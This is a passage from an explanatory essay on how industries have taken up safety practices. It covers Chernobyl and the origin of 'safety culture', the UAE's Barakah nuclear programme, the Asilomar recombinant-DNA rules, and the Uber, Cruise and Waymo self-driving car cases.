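Soviet engineers had seen the void effect in 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant showed that a local surge could damage an RBMK. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods could increase the reactor's power. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he never did, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended in the meantime. According to the IAEA group, many people apparently believed that the conditions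 in which this rod effect mattered would never occur.

Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. They received one of its lessons as a rule, without the reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that after 1975 the instructions required operators to shut the reactor down if the reserve in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 control rods. The operators thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with too small a reserve, the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. They could not easily check the reserve, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Trotsky would have called this lesson "debased", although it passed between two Soviet plants rather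 than between countries.

Steinberg's commission found that the Chernobyl design fell well short of the Soviet standards in force when engineers drew it up. The authorities approved it anyway, and the regulator was neither independent nor strong enough to object. The Soviet Union therefore needed someone with the power to enforce its existing rules, not new rules from abroad. China's airlines had the same need before 2002.

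Steinberg explains the failure mainly by economics. The government pressed the industry to produce electricity quickly, so that it could export the oil and gas its power stations would otherwise burn. Soviet factories could not mass-produce the heavy steel vessels for the country's other main reactor type, but they could easily make the parts of an RBMK. The institutes that designed the RBMK belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a vast organisation that was responsible for nuclear weapons and had its own closed cities. Steinberg admires the ministry's achievements, but he thinks its "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" made it arrogant.

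Lack of knowledge explains little of the delay. According to Dyatlov, a commission recommended changing the rods in 1976, and engineers had a new design ready in December 1984. Steinberg dates the first programme of safety improvements to May and June 1986, within weeks of the explosion.

### The origin of "safety culture"

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov gave a different explanation to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The delegation blamed an improbable series of rule violations by the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. INSAG found this plausible and repeated much of it in its first report that September. By then, Steinberg says, the Soviet leadership had concluded that the designers had made crude errors. He suspects that the ministry persuaded the government to hide them. When his own commission asked the design institutes for the reactor's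 records, they refused, and he had to read the radioactive originals in a room at the Supreme Court.

In its 1986 report, INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" for the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. The panel formally defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). In a good safety culture, safety issues are an overriding priority and get "the attention warranted by their significance". Good procedures are necessary but not enough if people follow them mechanically. The panel also expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added a long list of questions for organisations to ask about themselves, which works only if the people answering want to find problems.

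INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade this, though one should have |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow it, and did; it probably made no difference to the accident |
| They ran all eight main pumps at once | No document forbade it, though the flow in some pumps was too high |
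| They let the reserve of rods fall too low | True, and more dangerous than anyone had said, but they probably did not know the figure |

The panel now put more weight on the design and the regulators. It also extended the charge of poor safety culture to the whole Soviet nuclear industry, including the designers. The charge fits the designers better than the operators, since the designers knew about the rods and left them in service. The panel still thought the operators had shown very poor judgement, above all in changing the test on the spot when they could not bring the reactor to the planned power.

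Dyatlov thought this was still unfair. He had written the plan for the test and was in the control room that night. He suffered severe burns and a very high dose of radiation, and later spent nearly four years in prison. He argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that the crew pressed the shutdown button calmly, because the work was finished, and that the emergency system itself blew up the reactor. He asked how operators could compensate for design errors that nobody had told them about. He also wrote that the 700 megawatts in the plan had nothing to do with safety, and that he had chosen the figure himself for a check on some valves.

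Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he has good support on the cause of the explosion. Steinberg's commission agreed with him, and Steinberg says that the designers' own institutes reached much the same view in 1991. Dyatlov is less convincing about the test. He concedes that the crew overlooked a fall in the reserve to eight rods. INSAG adds that with the rods raised so far, even a sound design could not have shut the reactor down quickly. The crew had a reason to stop once the reactor was in a state nobody had planned, whatever the designers had kept from them.

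### What the Emirates imported

The Emirates published their nuclear policy in April 2008, after a 2007 study found that they would run short of electricity. They promised to follow the IAEA's standards and invite its inspectors. They also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can yield material for bombs.

The UAE ordered its work according to the IAEA's Milestones approach, a guide for countries that have never had nuclear power. The guide divides preparation into three phases, which end when the country is ready to commit to a nuclear program, to invite bids for a plant, and to operate one. In each phase the government has to address the same 19 issues, from legislation and staff to the electricity grid and radioactive waste. In Trotsky's terms, the guide lists the stages that even a latecomer should go through, though a latecomer can do so faster than the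 pioneers did.

A September 2009 law created the UAE's nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), which began with 17 employees. That December, the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) ordered four reactors for Barakah, on the Gulf coast, from a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO). FANR had to license a site in February 2010, before it had any regulations of its own, so it worked from IAEA guidance and American references. It then modeled its regulations on IAEA standards and foreign rules.

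ENEC applied to build the first two reactors in December 2010. The application included a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ENEC says that the application was about 9,000 pages long and drew substantially on the work of the Korean regulator, which had already licensed two reactors of the same design, Shin-Kori 3 and 4. These served as the "reference plant", so FANR could use the Korean evaluation wherever the two plants were the same and concentrate on the differences. In a presentation of its work, FANR listed the site, departures from the Korean plant, and severe accidents among its main concerns.

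Even this took more expertise than FANR had. According to the IAEA, FANR hired three technical support organisations, expert bodies that assist regulators, from Europe and the United States. Korean regulators helped to train its staff. China's regulator had started with five-week courses, whereas FANR employed experienced foreign regulators directly. These foreign regulators were a substitute in Gerschenkron's sense, because the Emirates had no engineers of their own with long experience of reactors.

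In March 2011, while FANR was still reviewing the application, a tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. FANR asked ENEC to reassess its design, and ENEC submitted the result at the end of December. FANR's director general, Christer Viktorsson, says in the IAEA's *Governing New Nuclear Power Programmes* (2021) that his agency approved 31 design changes. FANR licensed construction in July 2012, sixteen months after the accident. The Soviet Union had seven years to act on Three Mile Island before Chernobyl. But the Emirates had the easier task, because changing a design costs much less than changing a reactor that is already supplying power.

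The IAEA sent 11 review missions to the United Arab Emirates between 2011 and 2019, on subjects including regulation, emergency planning and security. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the leader of a 2011 mission was "impressed by the speed" with which the country had set up its regulator. The missions come by invitation and can't close a plant, but they can return to check on progress. The IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2022) reports that a team returning in 2019 found that the country had carried out every recommendation on emergency planning from four years earlier.

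The Emirates probably took such care partly because they had to buy their reactors. They signed cooperation agreements with France, the United States and South Korea before placing the order, and a government that looked careless would have had trouble finding a seller. These agreements dealt more with weapons than with operator training, so they explain only some of that care. The Soviet ministry, by contrast, designed and built its own reactors and needed no foreign consent. Suppliers can choose to insist on safety when a latecomer depends on them.

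### Why it still took twelve years

The first reactor at Barakah started up on 31 July 2020, a little over twelve years after the Emirates published their policy, and began commercial operation in April 2021. The original target was 2017, but in May of that year ENEC postponed operation to 2018. NucNet's *WANO Says UAE's First Nuclear Plant Is Ready For Startup* (2020) gives the company's reasons: international assessments, more time for the staff to become proficient, and lessons from Shin-Kori 3. A year later Nawah, the operating company, postponed fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020 so that it could prepare its operators and obtain FANR's approval, according to its *Next phase of preparations for Barakah* (2018).

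Nawah, the operating company, presented this delay as the conservative decision that "a healthy nuclear safety culture" requires. Nawah had an interest in describing the delay this way, but the problem was real: an IAEA team that visited in 2018 also found that the operator still had to complete its arrangements for running the plant. The builders had finished the first reactor by then, but it could not start for about two years, mainly because the organisation that would run it was not ready.

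When the Emirates ordered four reactors, no reactor of that model was running anywhere. The design was based on reactors that South Korea had run for decades, and the Korean regulator had approved it in 2002. Shin-Kori 3, the reference plant, did not enter operation until December 2016. The Emirates could therefore use its safety analysis in 2010 but had to wait six more years for operating experience.

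The Emirates still depend heavily on foreign staff. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2016 that 77 of FANR's 202 employees came from abroad, including 63 of the 146 in its operations division. Emiratis made up 72 per cent of FANR's staff by January 2022, and Viktorsson says it no longer needs outside technical bodies for licensing and inspection. The plant has further to go, since only 42 of its 123 certified reactor operators were Emirati in 2022, and a Korean company had promised more than 300 experienced staff until 2030. In 2011 an IAEA team had already identified long-term development of domestic capacity as an important issue. Hired experts bring habits that manuals don't contain, but the Emirates can keep them only if the experts pass them on before they leave.

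The Emirates also had to guard against counterfeit and fraudulent parts, which had been a problem in South Korea's own nuclear programme. Such parts are a problem for a regulator that relies on a reference plant, because an evaluation of the design assumes that each part matches its documentation. FANR inspected the site and the suppliers' factories for them, rather than treating the Korean licence as proof that Korean suppliers were honest. It reported in 2016 that it had found none at Barakah, which is somewhat reassuring, though this was the regulator's account of its own inspections.

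All four reactors were running by September 2025, when The Korea Times (2025) reported that they supplied up to a quarter of the country's energy demand. Viktorsson called the cooperation with South Korea a role model for other newcomers. Most of the evidence for this comes from the Emirates, their suppliers and the IAEA, all of which helped build the programme. The operating record is too short to show whether Viktorsson is right. The first RBMK started in 1973, more than twelve years before Chernobyl, whereas the oldest reactor at Barakah has run for little more than six years. The delays are better evidence, since a state that cared only about appearances could have started the reactor sooner.

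FANR's own work became much faster with practice. Its review of the operating licence for the first reactor took about five years and involved some 2,000 requests for further information and more than 180 inspections. The review for the second took about eight months. The two reactors are identical, so much of the analysis carried over, but Viktorsson also credits what his staff learned from the first review.

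## Gene-splicing research, which set safety rules before any accident

The Emirates could build on the safety case of a reactor that South Korea had already licensed. The biologists who first spliced genes in the early 1970s had no such model, but they agreed on safety rules in 1975, before the technique had harmed anyone. They took many of those rules from laboratories that handled dangerous microbes.

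Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. Bernard Talbot, an official of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, describes a typical experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their chromosome. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid and also cuts up DNA from another species, such as a frog. The cut ends stick to each other, so some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA included. The researcher puts such a loop back into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. The foreign piece usually adds less than a thousandth to the bacterium's DNA, but it can make the bacterium produce a new protein, such as insulin.

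### A pause before any accident

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join genes from a monkey virus, SV40, to bacterial genes and put the hybrids into *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg then consulted other scientists, including virologists in an NIH building dedicated to colleagues who had died of infections caught at work. That autumn he postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. Gene splicers could learn from fatal accidents that had already happened in older branches of microbiology.

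In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory in San Francisco had found a convenient cutting enzyme, told a conference that scientists could use it to splice DNA from different sources. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, so the group feared that such DNA might spread widely among people and animals. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile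 research would suffer.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted only about seven months, which must have made it easier to keep.

### What the biologists borrowed and what they had to invent

In February 1975 about 90 American scientists and 60 from other countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Berg and four other organisers reported the result in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

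They described four levels of containment. The lowest followed the routine of clinical microbiology laboratories, with lab coats, prompt disinfection and no eating at the bench. The highest used facilities already designed for highly infectious microbes, with airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The working group on animal viruses likewise started from the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses. The biologists could borrow these measures because they feared a familiar kind of accident, an infection escaping from the laboratory, and a filter that stops ordinary bacteria also stops bacteria with a frog gene in them.

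Many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training with dangerous microbes, which left them poorly prepared to use these methods. They handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with bacteria that cause epidemics. Fredrickson reports that they rather sheepishly admitted they had too little. The organisers banned mouth pipetting above the lowest level and called for training everyone involved, because the other precautions depended on it.

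Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged the conference to add "biological containment", which meant using bacteria, plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Most of these did not exist yet, so researchers could not borrow them. A group of phage specialists designed a safer phage overnight, but somebody still had to build and test it. The organisers expected such organisms to reduce the risk by "many orders of magnitude" and told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them. Some experiments stayed off limits for the time being, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

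Fear of outside control helped produce the agreement. The evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents. One suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The next day, only four or five people voted against the provisional statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter that started the pause.

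### Rules that came with the money

The day after the conference closed, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976 the NIH replaced them with detailed guidelines, which it described as stricter than Asilomar's (NIH, 1976). The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the second and third biological levels, researchers had to use *E. coli* much less likely to survive an escape, for example because it needed nutrients scarce in nature or because sunlight and bile killed it. For each kind of permitted experiment, the guidelines specified the required levels of physical and biological containment.

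Congress never made the guidelines law, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) points out that federal agencies could enforce them on anyone who took federal money. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, thinks this worked because the federal government funded most gene-splicing research in the 1970s. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he writes that Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without authorisation, and that the NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. China's airlines had needed a regulator that could ground them, and losing a grant came close to grounding a university biologist.

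Companies were largely outside this arrangement. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies used other powers to make private laboratories comply, but Talbot describes a voluntary scheme. Few private laboratories were splicing genes at the time, so whether they had to comply mattered less than it would have later.

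The field's small size and lack of commercial products also helped. Berg could gather much of the field's elite in one chapel, and in 1975 the rules would not delay anyone's profits because the technique had no practical application. These conditions didn't last. By Walters's figures, American industry spent slightly less than the federal government on health research in 1986 but almost 40 per cent more in 1995, so by then a threat to withhold grants would have covered much less of the work.

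### Testing the feared danger

The early rules made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because the experiments most likely to reveal a danger were banned or needed the strictest containment, known as P4. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described two P4 laboratories that were almost ready, one in a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds and the other in former germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The NIH planned to begin "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses in the trailer that summer.

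The best known of the risk experiments used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents, but is not known to harm people. A group under Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH spliced the virus's DNA into plasmids and phages and grew these in weakened *E. coli*. They gave the material to mice and looked for antibodies to polyoma, which would show infection. This was a sensitive test of whether bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to the animal they lived in. The group reported in *Science* in 1979 that live bacteria carrying the spliced plasmids did not infect the mice. Some phages that carried two copies of the viral DNA end to end did cause infections when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself.

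The historian Susan Wright thinks the planners chose an easy test. Grist, an environmental magazine, supports her view with remarks from the planning of these risk experiments. One was that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would go "politically in the wrong direction", and another described the choice as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are embarrassing, but the guidelines required weakened *E. coli* for much of the riskier work, so the experiment did test what laboratories would be doing. It is much weaker evidence about hardier bacteria. According to Grist, some animals also developed tumours, and no major journal published this. That charge looks overstated, since *Science* published the group's tumour tests in hamsters later in 1979.

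By then the NIH had begun to relax the rules based on other evidence. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the scientists there had little time to absorb it. More than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had also produced no sign of harm. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest ones altogether. It created a procedure for changing the rules, which the 1976 version had lacked, and then revised them about every three months.

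Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He blames the trouble more on the lack of a procedure for revising the first rules than on their strictness, because without one, any proposal to relax the rules could look like an attempt to break them.

### Trial and error, with the errors kept small

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that caution of this kind usually makes people less safe. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) opens with what he considers the two basic approaches to risk, "trial and error" and "trial without error". In the first, people try new things and correct what goes wrong. In the second, they may try only what they already know to be harmless. But they often can't know this without trying, so a society that insists on the second approach gives up knowledge that would have made it safer. It also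 keeps whatever older dangers the new technology would have reduced. Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience, the ability to recover and learn from errors, to anticipation, which Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes him as calling "a mode of control by a central mind".

Wildavsky agreed, however, that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that where the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

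Gene splicing supports part of his argument. The fears were exaggerated, as some of the scientists who had raised them soon said. The strictest rules applied to the experiments that could have shown this sooner. By the early 1980s some of Asilomar's organisers wanted the NIH to abolish its committee and make the remaining rules voluntary.

The scientists at Asilomar still allowed trial and error. They let most experiments go ahead in places where a mistake would probably be contained, and the results were a large part of the case for relaxing the rules. An escaped organism can multiply, and in 1975 nobody had good grounds for ruling out an escape that would be impossible to recover from. Taking two or three years to find out seems reasonable. Containment limited the harm from errors enough for scientists to learn from them, though it is disputed whether AI developers can do the same.

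The case is weaker evidence that borrowed rules prevent accidents. Laboratories did more of this work as the rules were loosened, and according to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of it produced no new epidemic pathogen. The original precautions probably guarded against very little. Biologists did adopt a safety practice without first suffering a disaster, but they never faced a serious danger that would have shown how well they had adopted it.

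### Who decided, and what they left out

On the third day at Asilomar, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. Its signers, who included molecular biologists, did not believe their profession could regulate gene splicing wisely by itself. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

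The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to the NIH policing the research because it also paid for most of it. China's aviation agency had a similar conflict when it ran the airlines it was supposed to discipline. Walters concedes that there are good theoretical reasons to separate the two jobs, but thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well, partly because the committee met in public and later added more outsiders. He had been a member, so he is not a neutral judge. The NIH's control of the money created the conflict of interest, but it also gave the agency the power to enforce the rules.

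Laypeople were less hostile to the research than many scientists feared. Rice News' *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that opponents at a packed hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976 held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" The city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. Talbot writes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

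The organisers had also kept the agenda narrow. According to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), they excluded human genetic intervention and "possible abuses of the research" and dealt with "the means, not the ends". This probably helped 150 people agree in three and a half days, but it left out biological weapons. The Asilomar rules were of little use against those, because an airlock and a weakened bacterium protect against accidents, and someone who wants to make a weapon can choose a stronger bacterium.

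A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, "The Spirit of Asilomar", took up some of these omissions. A broader group discussed biological weapons, AI and other subjects, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had addressed the scientists in 1975, told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about dangers had prompted the original meeting, but that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". The biologist Matthew Cobb was more generous, and began his report, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), by telling people who use insulin that they should be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar.

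Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds attended the 2025 Asilomar meeting as one of 50 invited "Next Generation Leaders". Her account is headlined *The new "Spirit of Asilomar": Move fast, don't ask questions* (2025). Participants also drafted statements called "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 of them as authors or endorsers before publication, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In 1975, the NIH turned the scientists' statement into rules for federally funded laboratories within a day.

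## Self-driving cars and the safety methods they inherited

Developers of self-driving cars had more safety practice to draw on than the biologists at Asilomar, who borrowed what they could from microbiology and had to invent the rest. Car makers already had detailed safety standards, and any company could read about how aviation and nuclear power managed risk. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all had access to this material but used it very differently.

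### What the companies could borrow

Car makers offered standards for functional safety, chiefly ISO 26262, which covers failures in a car's electronics. Engineers ask what would happen if, for example, a steering sensor failed. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. The worse the rating, the stricter the requirements for design and testing. This works well for a driverless car's wiring and computers but less well for its driving, because nobody is at the wheel to keep control and the software can misjudge a street even when every component works as designed.

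A safety case, like the one for the Barakah reactors, can cover such misjudgements because it can draw on any kind of evidence. The developer divides the overall claim of safety into smaller claims and supports each one. Aurora, a self-driving vehicle developer, gives the example of maintenance, where the evidence includes its requirements and procedures. Aurora adapted the method from other industries, including aviation, rail and medical devices. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around the safety case.

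A safety management system is an organisation's standing procedure for finding hazards, reducing them and checking the results. Wichner, Wishart and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Safety Management System for the Automated Vehicle Industry*, note that the versions proposed for self-driving cars borrow heavily from aviation, although the two industries differ in many ways. One difference is that an airline usually buys an aircraft that a regulator has already certified. A robotaxi company designs the driving software, tests it on public streets and runs the service, so it has to find the faults in its own design.

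### Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not infer that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

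The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system would not brake hard, even to soften the impact. Preventing the crash then depended on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman.

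The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The two systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a dummy on a closed course. Uber did not have to copy this safety practice, because it was already in the car. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and the two systems ran together.

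Uber had also dropped one of its own precautions. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or manager who worked only on safety.

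The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and traced Uber's contribution to its "inadequate safety culture". The IAEA's experts had introduced the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl. The NTSB was right to look beyond the operator. Research in many fields shows that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automated systems, and get worse as the systems improve. Uber's design relied on its operators to watch for such failures alone and at night.

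Very little compelled Uber to do better. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers held permits to test in California.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed that December. A year later it was still driving only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded an alert if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also created an independent safety department and hired an experienced aviation safety manager to build a safety management system. It could change a radar frequency in months, but it expected the new system to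 take until 2024 because that meant changing how a thousand people dealt with risk. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group to Aurora in December 2020, so nobody found out how well its own system would have worked.

### Cruise had a safety management system

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had already adopted the kind of safety management system that Uber lacked. The Robot Report describes a company-wide system like those in aviation, nuclear energy, and oil and gas. Employees had a way to report safety concerns, and a board of outside experts, including former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart, reviewed the company's safety.

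On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. By the account of Koopman, a safety engineer, the Cruise car had been tracking both the woman and the other car. It predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It then lost track of her. It could still have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Instead, it hit her at almost 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath.

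A twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet. It had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a stable stop that makes another crash less likely. Cruise's consultants found no hardware or software failure, so a standard for failing electronics is not designed to catch this kind of danger. Some Cruise staff said that expecting the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash was an "insane hypothetical".

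Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), points to two ways to avoid the dragging. Cruise could have made the car wait for a remote worker's approval before it moved again, or kept a safety driver on board while it was still developing the technology, and neither step required a new invention. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Remote contractors in Arizona saw and heard the car run over the pedestrian within seconds. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco discovered the dragging on its own early the next morning. When Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published, concluded that the company had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing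 the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone in those briefings.

The written report is harder to excuse. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging and did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the November 2024 settlement. Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge, paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors deferred the case in return.

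By then Cruise's robotaxi business was close to its end. California had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had failed to disclose information, and Cruise stopped its cars across the country. Its chief executive and many other leaders left. GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, according to the timeline in *AV Safety Incidents, Near-Misses, and Lessons Learned from Production Deployments*.

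Cruise's safety management system may have prevented other crashes, so one crash cannot show that it was useless. But such a system is meant to get bad news to the people who need it, and this time it did so slowly inside the company and failed to inform the regulator. China's aviation authorities had the same difficulty in 2022, when they investigated a crash with modern methods but did not publish the findings. Like China's airlines after 2002, Cruise faced an authority with the power to stop it, but California used that power only after the injury. Cruise did not last long enough to show whether it had learned anything.

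### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Before it releases a new version of its software, it checks test results against preset criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates. Its safety case explains why this process is adequate and gives the evidence. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some crashes, so someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable. Waymo decides this itself, though it also needs permits in California. In the Emirates, by contrast, the nuclear regulator spent years questioning the operator's case before a reactor could start.

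Waymo does publish its results. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported on the latest release, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. The comparison includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of them to the police.

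On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The table shows the injury crashes by type, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
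| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Software can do more to keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front than to keep it from being hit from behind. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often, according to Smart Cities Dive.

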